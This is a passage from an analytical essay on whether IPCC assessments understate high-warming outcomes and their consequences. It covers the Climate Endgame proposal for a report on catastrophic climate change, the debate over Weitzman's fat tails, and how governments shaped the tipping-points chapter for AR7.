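Brysse and colleagues think political attacks are only part of the explanation, since IPCC authors come from all over the world and the pattern began before some of the worst attacks. They put more weight on scientists' own values, such as restraint and dispassion. Many geologists in the 1980s resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no industry had a stake in the question.

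In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeller and co-author of the test of 17 projections, calls the evidence for "least drama" "weak tea". He points out that some scientists are happy to make dramatic predictions. In the 2010s, a few predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and Schmidt and others criticised them because the claim had no physical basis. Schmidt also doubts that scientists play down the worst cases to keep the public hopeful, since they can't know what effect that would have. In a comment under the article, Stefan Rahmstorf disagreed with the first point. He wrote that people who have always lived in a stable world find it hard to believe in a very different one, and that scientists who take bold positions risk ridicule and lost credibility.

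Schmidt and Brysse disagree about motives more than about what happened. Schmidt attributes the ice-sheet cases to a bias towards quantitative reasoning, and AR4's projections did leave out the ice flow that models couldn't handle. Leaving things out makes a projection milder only if most of the missing processes would make matters worse, as ice flow would, and as would carbon from thawing permafrost, which IPCC projections up to AR4 also left out. A preference for what models can calculate could therefore make projections milder even if scientists weren't afraid of anything. This is probably the better explanation, because the IPCC underestimated ice loss, which models handled badly, but did much better on global temperature, which models handle well.

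The effect of consensus is harder to isolate. Rahmstorf suggests that writing by consensus favours the lowest common denominator, which would cut out even plausible worst cases. AR4 projected a sea-level rise of tens of centimetres, and soon afterwards several scientists published estimates of up to 2 metres, so Brysse and colleagues suspect that groups are more cautious than individuals. But a group that discards outliers should discard low ones as readily as high ones. Consensus would then pull estimates towards the middle, not down, unless the group also preferred low estimates. Some outliers should also be discarded. Schmidt cites a dramatic claim about rapid ice loss that better statistical analysis later tempered.

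The IPCC can assess only what others publish, which it puts at about 50,000 papers. Jehn and colleagues searched Web of Science and Google Scholar for temperatures and found a distribution very similar to that in IPCC reports, though there were too many false hits to give firm numbers. If researchers neglect high warming, IPCC authors will have little research on it to assess.

IPCC reports leave out research published after their deadlines. New methods for estimating ice loss came out too late for AR4. Some research showing that temperature records had missed part of the warming came out too late for AR5, whose range Climate Lab Book now calls "a little cautious". But a deadline makes a report milder only when the later research points to worse outcomes. AR6 used the ice-cliff model before later studies weakened the case for a rapid collapse, so its deadline left a higher estimate in the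 report.

The 1.5 and 2 °C targets have the clearest connection to the word counts. Governments formally adopted the 2 °C goal in 2010 and added 1.5 °C in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and the mentions shifted in AR5 and again in AR6. Jehn and colleagues consider the targets the likely cause, and their critics on the forum agree. The two sides disagree about whether research has shifted along with the wording.

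Government approval explains little of the shift in mentions, because most of the counted words are in the chapters, which governments examine less closely than the synthesis reports. Jehn and colleagues also found that synthesis reports usually have the most balanced coverage of temperatures. Governments kept the burning embers diagram out of AR4, but in 2021 they tried and failed to delete text on low-likelihood outcomes. They probably have more influence at the start, when they agree the outlines and commission special reports on subjects such as 1.5 °C.

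### The highest scenario and the missing consequences

RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5 are the best evidence against the idea that research favours mild outcomes. A critic on the forum objected that almost every graph of impacts in AR6 includes RCP8.5, including those on crops, coral reefs, shorelines and marine life. According to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*, AR5's best estimate for RCP8.5 was 4.3 °C of warming by 2081–2100. Researchers who use it for the end of the century are therefore studying a world more than 4 °C warmer, but a count of temperature mentions misses their work if they never write "4 °C". The critic added that many studies combine RCP8.5 with SSP3, a future whose slow economic growth could not produce such high emissions, which would make the research too pessimistic.

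Jehn replied that the team had also counted scenario names. Mentions of RCP8.5 and of the lowest scenario each rose by about 10 per cent between AR5 and AR6, while mentions of RCP6.0 fell. Jehn argued that the shift in the temperatures mentioned was much stronger than the shift in scenarios. But mentions of RCP8.5 should have fallen if authors had turned away from high warming, so the scenario count supports the critic on this point.

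Even so, researchers can use a high scenario constantly and still learn little about the consequences of high warming. AR6's best estimate of warming under SSP5-8.5 is 2.4 °C in the middle of this century, so a study that stops at 2050 doesn't show the effects of 4 °C. Researchers also often choose the highest scenario because its effects stand out clearly from natural variability and from the lowest scenario. This is a good way to find out whether warming affects fish stocks, and roughly how much, but researchers can do it without studying what happens to the people who depend on the fish.

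Most such studies also cover one sector at a time. Tigchelaar and colleagues calculated maize losses at 4 °C in detail but did not examine the effects on prices, hunger or political unrest. More studies of single crops at 4 °C would increase the amount of high-warming research without filling that gap.

A literature like this can overstate the chance of high warming and understate the harm it would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4 °C of warming has a true chance of 5 per cent and would cause 100 units of harm. Researchers who give it a 50 per cent chance but count only 10 units of harm, because they leave out knock-on effects, get the same expected loss of 5 units. But a government would prepare differently for a probable moderate loss than for an improbable disaster. It might adapt its farms gradually in either case, but build up grain reserves and agree with other exporters not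 to ban trade only if it were preparing for the disaster.

IPCC projections have run low for ice sheets in several reports but not for global temperature, so the charge that they run low in general is wrong. The reports' wording has shifted towards 1.5 and 2 °C, but this is only moderate evidence that research has shifted too, and the use of RCP8.5 is evidence against such a shift. The evidence that consequences have been neglected is much stronger because it doesn't depend on counting mentions of temperatures. IPCC authors themselves reported a shortage of research on economic losses at 3 °C and above in AR5, and on emergent risks in AR6. AR7's highest emissions scenario is lower than before, which should reduce the overstatement of high emissions. It could also worsen the neglect of consequences if researchers take it as a reason to stop studying worlds 4 °C warmer.

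## The arguments for and against a report on catastrophic climate change

Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and ten co-authors published *Climate Endgame* in August 2022. The paper called for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change to address the neglect of consequences. The IPCC had published fourteen special reports by then, none of them on extreme warming. The paper suggested widening an existing proposal for a special report on tipping points in the AR7 cycle.

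At least four groups of researchers replied in letters to the journal, and Kemp's team answered each of them. All four groups agreed that someone should study the worst outcomes. They disagreed about how much attention such outcomes already get, who should assess them and what harm the attention might do.

### The proposal and its definitions

Kemp and colleagues use "extreme" for the warming and "catastrophic" for the harm. Extreme climate change means warming of 3 °C or more by 2100. A global catastrophe means that, within years or decades, a quarter of the world's people die (about 2 billion at today's population) and critical systems such as food supply break down severely. "Global decimation" has the same definition, but with a loss of 10 per cent of the population. Climate change counts as catastrophic if it could plausibly make a significant contribution to the risk of such a loss,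 so it needn't be the only cause, and the warming needn't be extreme.

They chose 3 °C partly because it is well above the Paris targets and partly because self-amplifying changes might make it impossible to stop warming there. But under AR7's Medium scenario, the median warming in 2100 is 2.9 °C, so the world would have almost an even chance of reaching what they call extreme. This strengthens their argument that researchers have studied such warming too little, but it also makes "extreme" an odd name for that level of warming.

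They admit that the death thresholds, which they intend as rough guides, are partly arbitrary. They chose 10 per cent to represent a loss with historical precedents and 25 per cent to represent one without. IPCC authors would probably have more trouble with the vaguer words in the definition. If a drought helped to start a nuclear war, for example, they would have to judge whether warming had contributed "significantly". The thresholds would also exclude a famine that killed 500 million people, about 6 per cent of humanity. A special report could avoid that problem by describing a range of death tolls instead of testing each outcome against a fixed threshold.

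The research agenda has four strands:

- the long-term state of the Earth under extreme warming, including tipping points that set off others
- the ways in which warming could cause mass death and illness, chiefly famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects
- the fragility of societies, meaning how their weaknesses and their own responses could spread the damage
- "integrated catastrophe assessments", which would combine these with other dangers such as war and pandemics.

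The fourth strand includes what Kemp and colleagues call latent risk. A country might cope with lower harvests in peacetime, but the same losses could prevent it from recovering after a nuclear war. To study such combinations, Kemp and colleagues suggest running a set of standard catastrophic scenarios through models of trade, finance and food.

Kemp and colleagues base their case that a catastrophe is possible partly on the past. Climate change played a role in all five mass extinctions of the past half-billion years and in the collapse or transformation of several earlier societies. This history is weak evidence about the odds today, since those societies had no world grain market to draw on. Kemp and colleagues accept that trade can cushion shocks but point out that networks with a few dominant suppliers have their own weaknesses.

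### Why decisions might need the worst case

Their main argument is that nobody can manage a risk sensibly without knowing how bad it could get. A small example shows how far this is true. Suppose a government can choose between a weak climate policy and a strong one, and a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The numbers are invented and could stand for trillions of dollars.

| Policy | Cost | Further loss if catastrophe comes | Total without catastrophe | Total with catastrophe |
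|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Strong | 3 | 20 | 3 | 23 |

If the probability of catastrophe is p, the weak policy has an expected cost of 1 + 100p and the strong one 3 + 20p. The two are equal when p = 2.5 per cent. At 1 per cent the weak policy has the lower expected cost (2 against 3.2), and at 5 per cent the strong one does (4 against 6).

Under deep uncertainty, nobody can estimate the probability p. Kemp and colleagues therefore recommend the minimax rule, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes. The strong policy's worst outcome is 23, compared with 101 for the alternative, so the rule favors the strong policy at any value of p, even one in a million.

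This is also the weakness of minimax. A third policy might cost 20 and lose only 2 in a catastrophe. Its worst outcome is 22, so under minimax the government chooses it over the strong policy, paying 17 more for certain to end up 1 better off if the catastrophe happens. By expected cost, the third policy is better than the strong one only if the probability of catastrophe is above 94 per cent.

Minimax also requires judgement about likelihood, because someone has to decide which outcomes are plausible enough to count. Kemp and colleagues mention simulations in which a type of low cloud breaks up at carbon dioxide levels that the world could approach by 2100, adding about 8 °C of warming, but they call such effects largely speculative. Including this case changes the worst outcome a planner has to consider, and minimax provides no basis for deciding whether to include it.

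As an alternative, they mention ranking policies by a weighted sum of their best and worst outcomes, as a British review of the economics of biodiversity suggested. In the two-policy example, the strong policy ranks higher if the weight on the worst outcome is above 2.5 per cent. The weight therefore acts like a probability, and a government still has to choose it.

The example does support a report on catastrophic outcomes, though for a slightly different reason. A government only needs to know whether p is above or below the break-even point, which depends on the size of the losses. If both losses were ten times larger, the break-even point would fall from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent. Finding out how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore settle a decision even if its probability remains vague.

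But the losses matter to the decision only if policy can change them. If losses in a catastrophe were still 99 under the strong policy, that policy would not be worth its extra cost at any probability. A special report that described terrible outcomes without assessing how far emissions cuts or grain reserves would reduce the losses would not help with this part of the decision.

### Weitzman's fat tails

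In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that improbable disasters could matter more than anything else in a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy, including the discount rate, which economists had disputed for years.

The argument starts with how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes become more extreme. They fall exponentially or faster in a thin tail, and more slowly in a fat tail, for example as a power of the outcome. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compared one curve of each kind for climate sensitivity. Both had a median of 3 °C and a 15 per cent chance of exceeding 4.5 °C, which was reasonable before AR6. The last two rows of the table, which are not from Weitzman, use the lognormal curve fitted earlier to AR6's range and a Pareto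 curve through the same median and 95th percentile.

| Curve for climate sensitivity | Above 4.5 °C | Above 6 °C | Above 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman, thin tail (normal) | 15% | 2% | 0.00007% |
| Weitzman, fat tail (Pareto) | 15% | 6% | 1.4% |
| AR6, lognormal | 10% | 1% | 0.005% |
| AR6, fat tail (Pareto) | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |

With AR6's narrower range, the fat-tailed estimate of the chance of a sensitivity above 10 °C falls to about a sixth of Weitzman's figure. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, also takes the narrower range to mean that catastrophic warming is less likely, though it warns that permafrost and tipping points leave a lot of uncertainty. But the two AR6 curves still give chances of a sensitivity above 10 °C that differ by a factor of about 40, and the evidence near the middle of the range can't show which is right.

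Weitzman gave a general reason to expect fat tails. Suppose scientists know the average outcome but have to estimate the spread around it from limited observations. Their estimate may be too low, so they should average the probability curves for many possible spreads, including large ones. The resulting curve has a fat tail even if each of the original curves has a thin one. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it thin, because extreme events rarely appear in the data.

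Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption (roughly, spending) is worth more to people who have less. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) uses a simple model in which consumption falls to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level when the world warms by T degrees. At 10 °C, people lose 91 per cent of their consumption. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a common assumption, an extra unit is then worth 11², or 121, times as much as it is today.

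The expected value of an extra unit is the sum of its value at each temperature multiplied by the probability of that temperature. With Pindyck's thin-tailed curve, the total is 13. With the fat-tailed curve, it grows without limit as higher temperatures are included, from about 8 for warming up to 10 °C to about 41 for warming up to 100 °C and about 198 for warming up to 1,000 °C. If the total is infinite, society should give up nearly all its income to avoid even a little warming. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

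### What the critics got right

Temperatures of 100 and 1,000 °C are absurd, and Pindyck argues that the infinity is too. Consumption near zero means death, which is very bad but not infinitely bad. He therefore assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising beyond a certain temperature. If that temperature is 10 °C, the total in his example is about 13 for both curves. At 15 °C, it is 17 for the fat tail and still 13 for the thin one. At 8 °C, the thin tail gives slightly more, 12 against 11, because the thin-tailed curve puts more probability on moderately high temperatures, so a fat tail doesn't automatically justify a stricter policy.

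Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that Weitzman's assumptions also imply that the world should spend 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it arrives. He adds that Weitzman's theorem does not include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their probability would not affect what anyone should do, as in the example of the strong policy that still loses 99.

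He also tested how fat the tail of economic disaster is, using the output of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Given that tail, the theorem would hold only if people's risk aversion were at least about 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. This evidence is useful, but a national collapse is a poor stand-in for a global catastrophe because other countries could still trade with the collapsed country and send aid.

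Nordhaus's criticism of Weitzman's numbers was stronger. Weitzman had averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 studies of climate sensitivity and got 7 °C. If the studies are even partly independent, combining them should narrow the range, but averaging their upper limits does not. AR6 combined its lines of evidence and got an upper limit of 5 °C.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the criticisms of the theorem and thought that only one kind survived, the objection to how it values near-zero consumption. He extended the theorem to include policies whose benefits are uncertain. With the damage function from Nordhaus's own model, a fat-tailed climate sensitivity and a risk aversion above 1.5, the best policy keeps carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level. Other standard formulas for valuing consumption give finite answers that depend much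 less on the tail. Choosing between the formulas means deciding how bad a catastrophe is for society, which is an ethical question. Millner also points out that the usual formulas ignore changes in population, which matters a great deal when the outcome in question is the death of 2 billion people.

Weitzman replied that infinity was "a side show". He worried that the answer depended so heavily on assumptions about conditions nobody has observed. The damage formula in Nordhaus's DICE model put the loss from 10 °C of warming at 19 per cent of output. If the economy grew at 2 per cent a year for two centuries, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which does not sound like a disaster. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus never meant the formula for such high temperatures. Pindyck's formula gives a loss of 91 per cent for the same warming.

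Weitzman made his own rough estimate of the value of avoiding catastrophic warming. He valued a life at about 200 years' income, based on what Americans are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. With his fat tail, greenhouse gases equivalent to 800 ppm of carbon dioxide would give about a 1-in-20 chance of eventually passing 10 °C. If that much warming killed everyone, avoiding the risk would be worth about ten years' income per person. He listed the estimate's flaws, including that the warming would take centuries. The same calculation with the two AR6 curves in the table gives about three years' income for the fat tail and one for the lognormal. All three values are large, but the largest is ten times the smallest, which is too wide a range for setting a carbon tax.

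This modest version of Weitzman's argument is enough to justify research on the tail. It requires only that improbable outcomes change the best policy by a lot, not that any quantity be infinite. Kemp and colleagues cite models in which including tipping points raises the best carbon price up to eightfold, although others find much smaller effects. Weitzman wanted more research on extremes and less on central estimates. He also wanted economists to be more modest about their advice, and that applies to advice based on fat tails too.

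### Whether a report would draw research

Kemp and colleagues expect a special report to prompt new research, as they say the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C did. For this claim they cite only the 2018 report itself, not a study of its effects. The claim is plausible, since mentions of 1.5 °C in IPCC reports rose sharply in the same period. But the Paris Agreement had already made 1.5 °C a goal, which gave scientists and funders a reason to study it even without the report. No treaty sets a similar goal for catastrophic climate change, so a report on it would probably prompt less research.

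The thin literature is a more awkward problem. Kemp and colleagues concede that there were very few publications on catastrophic scenarios for AR6 to assess. Many findings in an IPCC report on the subject could therefore be rated "limited evidence, low agreement". Much of the research the report prompted would also appear after its deadline.

A search for "climate catastrophe" may miss some relevant research. Kelman (2022), a disaster researcher at University College London, complained in a letter, *Connecting disciplines and decades*, that *Climate Endgame* had neglected decades of work on rare, severe accidents and on how societies interpret calamity. In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) agreed that there was a rich history to draw on and suggested that the special report could catalogue it, but maintained that few of these studies consider societal collapse or human extinction.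 Both points seem fair, since IPCC authors could learn a lot from disaster research about how a failure spreads from one system to another, but much less about what happens if it keeps spreading.

Legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and R. K. Craig doubted that the IPCC was the right body to write such a report and proposed an independent scientific agency modeled on the US Geological Survey. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, conceded that the IPCC is slow and that deciding by consensus makes work on extremes harder. They would welcome both but still preferred the IPCC, because few other bodies have its legitimacy and experience, and other governments might distrust an agency that belonged to one country.

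### Emergency measures and solar geoengineering

A government that knew the worst cases could also prepare for them. Kemp and colleagues propose a "tail risk treaty", under which countries would agree in advance to stronger commitments that take effect when early-warning indicators show an abrupt change approaching. The treaty depends on indicators that governments trust. For the AMOC, the best-studied case, the warning signs can suggest growing danger but can't reliably date an abrupt change, so countries would probably argue about whether the trigger had been reached.

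Their other example is solar geoengineering, mainly injecting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The worry is that someone who wants to deploy it could misuse an IPCC report on catastrophe by citing it as proof that the world has no choice.

An analysis of this risk that Kemp co-wrote found that particle injection could lead to a better median outcome than the warming it offsets, but a worse worst case. If war or an economic collapse interrupted the programme, the warming it had offset would arrive abruptly, which researchers call termination shock. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that injection costs 1, plus a loss of 10 if the climate proves catastrophic or 150 if the programme stops suddenly. A minimax planner who knew only about the first danger would expect a worst outcome of 11 and choose injection over both policies in the earlier table, but one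 who also knew about termination shock would expect a worst outcome of 151 and reject it.

A special report that covered the worst cases of warming but not those of geoengineering would therefore be biased towards geoengineering. Weitzman made a similar point about the risks of proposed solutions in general, including the risk that buried carbon dioxide might leak. Covering both sets of dangers in the same report would avoid this bias. The wider outline that Kemp and colleagues suggest would allow this but not guarantee it.

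### Public concern, fear and misuse

Kemp and colleagues also hope that knowing the worst cases would move people to act. They draw a parallel with 1980s research on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war, which they credit with strengthening public support for disarmament. This single parallel is weak evidence, partly because two governments held most of the nuclear weapons, whereas almost every country burns fossil fuels.

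Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, accept that much of the literature underestimates catastrophic impacts, but think that a research agenda built around them could make climate change look unsolvable and lead people to give up. They would rather put effort into communities of about 10,000 to a million people, which are small enough for people to trust one another and large enough to get things done. They think this would do more for resilience than another IPCC report.

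In *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered that there was no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks causes fatalism. They noted that one of the studies cited against them found that worry was the strongest predictor of support for climate action. Experiments on hopeful and fearful messages have had mixed results, and worrying about climate change in general also differs from reading that billions might die. Fatalism seems a more serious concern for headlines about the report than for the report itself, which few people outside government would read.

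Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke and Justin Ritchie raised a harsher version of the worry in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They noted that forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. They also cited a survey in which 45 per cent of young people said that thoughts about climate change harmed their daily lives. The survey can't show that catastrophic scenarios caused this distress, but alarm about overpopulation did lead to abuse.

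Kemp's team replied that open discussion is the better safeguard, that false reassurance also leads to dangerous policies, and that citizens should deliberate on the findings. The exchange with Ruhl and Craig suggests the concern has some basis. As Kemp and colleagues read them, the two scholars thought experts might develop responses, including forced relocation, without democratic consent. Kemp's team rejected this outright and warned that governments have used emergency powers to become more autocratic. IPCC reports may inform policy but don't prescribe it, which offers some protection, though a government could still quote one selectively.

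### Whether catastrophe already gets enough attention

Burgess and colleagues mainly objected that scientists already pay too much attention to catastrophic futures. The highest emissions scenarios, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, account for about half of the scenario mentions in WGII's recent reports. Burgess and colleagues considered these scenarios implausible, along with SSP3-7.0, which Kemp and colleagues had used to map extreme heat. They argued that SSP2-4.5 was a more plausible high scenario, with warming of 2.1 to 3.5 °C by 2100 and damage of about 2 to 15 per cent of world output. Even in a pessimistic future, income per person would more than double in most countries by 2100, and an economy that doubles and then loses 15 per cent is still 70 per cent larger.

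Later work has partly supported each side. AR7's scenarios leave out emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0, but warming under the highest AR7 scenario could still reach 4.4 °C by 2100, well above the range that Burgess and colleagues thought plausible.

In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) objected that their critics had confused high warming with catastrophe, and that counting scenarios doesn't measure research on catastrophe. This is their strongest reply, and the 15 per cent figure doesn't refute it, because such estimates largely leave out conflicts and cascades.

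They then argued that disaster could arise in any of five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and people's reactions. If each layer has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent.

This argument is much less persuasive than it looks. The 99 per cent figure is invented, and the sum assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. In the IPCC's own account of risk, harm requires a hazard, people exposed to it and some vulnerability, all together. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the probability would be one in 10 billion. Kemp and colleagues add that the layers aren't independent. But if one failure makes the others more likely, failures tend to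 occur together, and the chance of at least one drops from 5 per cent towards 1. The number of failures needed lies somewhere between one and five, and research on cascades could help to narrow it down.

They also argued that nobody should trust long-range forecasts, since even the best forecasters can't predict geopolitical events more than a year ahead. That is a good reason to doubt that high emissions are impossible, but it applies equally to any probability that a special report might give for the collapse of states in 2080.

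Kelman raised a different problem of priorities. Disaster researchers have found that everyday disasters tend to do more total harm to people than rare catastrophes do. Whether this holds for climate change depends on the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows. If ordinary climate disasters killed 50,000 people a year (an invented figure), they would kill 5 million in a century. A 1-in-400 chance of losing 2 billion people in that century would have the same expected toll. A 1-in-40 chance would have ten times that toll, and a 1-in-40,000 chance a hundredth of it.

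Grain reserves and a safety net for people who can't afford food protect against both an ordinary drought and a global shortage, so governments can start on them without first establishing how likely a global shortage is. Kemp and colleagues say that their agenda can proceed alongside the local work Bhowmik's team prefers. Supporting both is easier for research funders than for the IPCC, whose authors are volunteers. A food-security expert who joined a special report on catastrophe would have less time for the WGII chapters on the droughts that people already face.

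## What governments decided: no special report, but a new chapter

Kemp and colleagues wanted the IPCC to widen an existing proposal for a special report on tipping points. Governments discussed that proposal in January 2024, early in the AR7 cycle, but did not adopt it. A year later they gave tipping points and low-likelihood, high-impact events their own chapter in the WGI volume. The chapter covers much of the physical science that Kemp and colleagues wanted assessed, but little of the harm to people.

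### How governments commission a special report

Outside bodies or the IPCC's own members can propose a special report. The 2018 report on 1.5 °C began with an invitation from the 2015 Paris conference of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty behind the yearly climate talks. The Panel itself decided in 2016 to write a report on cities during AR7, which began seven years later. Once governments agree on a subject, a special report goes through the same steps as an assessment report, from the outline to line-by-line approval.

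The IPCC's *Principles and Procedures* refer to a "decision framework" with criteria for setting priorities among proposed reports. The Panel adopted the framework in 2003 and amended it in 2008. According to the IPCC's *Framework and Set of Criteria to Guide the Setting of Priorities* (2003), the framework grew out of questions governments considered in 2001, including whether shorter reports should supplement the comprehensive ones and whether the IPCC should respond to requests from the UNFCCC.

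Criteria can help to rank proposals, but the Panel decides by consensus, so a strong proposal can fail because a few governments hold out. In the debates over AR7, delegates and Co-Chairs kept returning to four considerations, and the proposal for a report on catastrophic change does well on only one of them:

- Demand. The UNFCCC had invited the IPCC to help with its review of progress and its work on adaptation. It had not asked for a report on catastrophe.
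- Literature. Saudi Arabia argued in 2025 that tipping points needed more research before the IPCC assessed them. That objection is stronger for mass famine or state collapse, where Kemp and colleagues concede that few studies exist.
- Overlap. The United States said that the Working Group reports could cover the subjects governments had suggested. This is true of ice sheets and ocean currents. It is much less true of a chain that runs from a failed harvest to a war, because no Working Group is responsible for the whole chain, and this is the best argument for a separate report.
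- Capacity. The same authors, Co-Chairs and support staff have to produce everything in a cycle.

### The session in Istanbul

Before the Panel met in Istanbul in January 2024, the IPCC Secretariat asked governments what they wanted from AR7. Nearly all wanted three Working Group reports, a synthesis and something in addition to the report on cities. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *60th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-60)* (2024), the subjects mentioned most often were tipping points, adaptation, and loss and damage (the harm that cutting emissions and adapting do not prevent).

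The governments that supported a report on tipping points differed on what it should cover. Several wanted it to include overshoot, which means exceeding a warming level and later returning to it.

| Proposed subject | Supporters included |
|---|---|
| Tipping points | Argentina, Spain |
| Tipping points, including loss and damage | Uruguay, Tanzania |
| Tipping points, adaptation, and loss and damage | Suriname |
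| Either tipping points or overshoot | Luxembourg |
| Overshoot and tipping points, with their consequences for adaptation and mitigation | Netherlands, Denmark |
| Risks to development, including shock events | Ukraine |

In the Bulletin's account, no delegation asked for a report on catastrophic climate change as Kemp and colleagues define it. The Dutch and Danish proposal came closest in form, since all three Working Groups would have written the report together. Other governments wanted reports on other subjects, such as adaptation (South Africa, Kenya, Iraq and Iran) or loss and damage (Niger, Libya and Guinea).

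A smaller group of delegates then looked for a heading to combine several proposals. By Friday the IPCC's Chair, Jim Skea, saw the group's discussions moving towards adaptation and asked whether everyone could accept a report on that. Tipping points were therefore no longer under consideration before the Panel had decided whether to produce a second special report.

The United States and China both preferred not to have a second special report. China said that fewer reports would reduce the burden on authors and let the Panel concentrate on quality. The United States worried that a second special report would delay the Working Group reports, which it wanted by 2028 for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's five-yearly review of progress. China, by contrast, insisted that completing the reports in 2028 was impossible. Both agreed that a full assessment of adaptation belonged in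 WGII's report.

WGII's leaders raised the strongest practical objection. Co-Chair Winston Chow said that, with the cities report already under way, a second special report on adaptation would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible". Katherine Calvin, a WGIII Co-Chair, had told delegates that a single Working Group report takes four full years from the call for scoping to release. Most governments were open to a broader second report, but Saudi Arabia, the United States, Chile and others warned that it might repeat the Working Group reports and overload WGII. A report on catastrophic change would also have added to WGII's workload, because most of its subject is harm to people, which WGII covers.

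The session overran by a night. After Skea announced that the Panel had failed to agree on a programme, a last huddle produced a text, which governments approved at about nine on Saturday morning. The text confirmed the cities report, two reports on methods for counting emissions, the three Working Group volumes, an update of old adaptation guidelines and a synthesis report by late 2029.

The Panel decides by consensus and could not agree on any second subject, so it commissioned no second report. It thus never rejected a report on tipping points on its merits. Ukraine suggested listing the ideas that didn't fit into AR7 so that governments could propose them for the next cycle, but the Bulletin's summary of the decision includes no such list.

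### The chapter that governments agreed instead

Experts drafted an outline of the WGI volume in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024, and governments negotiated it in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. Chapter 8 was new. The table compares the draft in the IPCC's *Proposed Chapter outlines of the Working Group I contribution* (2025) with the version that governments agreed on 1 March 2025. Both versions of the chapter title end with "in the Earth system".

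| | Draft, January 2025 | Agreed, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events | Abrupt changes, low-likelihood high impact events and critical thresholds, including tipping points |
| Meaning of "tipping point" | Left to the authors | Footnote with AR6's definition |
| Causes | Drivers | Drivers and the conditions in which the events occur |
| Evidence | Observations, models, past climates and Indigenous Peoples' knowledge | The same, with local knowledge added |
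| Climatic consequences | Regional to global | Local, regional and global |
| Thresholds | Critical thresholds, "including global warming levels" | System-specific thresholds, "including in the context of global warming levels" |
| Last item | Case studies and storylines | Deleted |

Both versions also cover how reversible the changes are, how their effects cascade and which indicators might give early warning.

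The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) shows where most of the changes came from. Singapore, Vanuatu, Brazil and Italy were among those who welcomed the chapter. India and Saudi Arabia objected to singling out tipping points, and India proposed putting "low probability, high impact events" in the title instead. Russia preferred "system-specific critical thresholds". Switzerland, with support from Senegal, France, Denmark and Norway, wanted to keep the focus on tipping points. After three days, India offered to accept a footnote setting out the reservations. On Friday morning, a small group produced a final title that accommodates all of these phrases, and the footnote became a definition.

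The draft referred only to "high impact events". India's proposal seems to have added "low-likelihood" to the title. Nine months later, participants in the Paris workshop recommended replacing both that label and the AR6 definition in the footnote.

The thresholds item changed slightly. India called it "deficient" to link critical thresholds to levels of global warming, while WGI's Co-Chair Xiaoye Zhang defended the link as relevant to policy. Under the agreed wording, authors can still say at what warming an ice sheet might tip, but a warming level no longer counts as a threshold in itself.

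Deleting the storylines probably matters most for extreme outcomes, since AR6 had used storylines where it could give no probability. India had complained earlier in the week that "subjective" storylines had been a problem in AR6's WGIII report, probably meaning narratives of future societies rather than physical storylines. The Co-Chairs added "physical climate" to make the distinction clear, but India and Saudi Arabia still questioned whether the storylines were needed and where they would stop. The draft had also listed storylines in the chapter on climate information, but the agreed WGI outline doesn't contain the word. Authors may still write storylines, but the outline doesn't assign them to any chapter.

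### What the chapter leaves to Working Group II

Chapter 8 goes no further than climatic consequences "relevant for impacts and risks". When Mongolia suggested looking at the socioeconomic side of tipping points, Zhang replied that this was outside WGI's scope. A chapter on the AMOC can therefore describe the shift in the tropical rain belt, but WGII has to assess the hunger that could result.

WGII's draft outline spread that work over several chapters, including those on food, on health, on losses and damages, and on poverty, livelihoods, mobility and fragility. Governments also disagreed there about some of the subjects that matter most for a catastrophe. Saudi Arabia opposed references to trade and conflict, while Ukraine wanted armed conflict added to the chapter on poverty and fragility.

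Of the four strands in Kemp and colleagues' research agenda, the long-term state of a very hot Earth belongs mainly in Chapter 8 of WGI and the chapters near it. WGII's chapters on food and health can cover mass death and illness, and its chapter on fragility can cover weak societies. No chapter seems to cover the fourth strand, which would combine climate change with dangers such as war and pandemics. The other three are divided between the two volumes, and even simultaneous crop failures would be split between WGI's chapters on regional extremes and WGII's on food.

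### The Paris workshop

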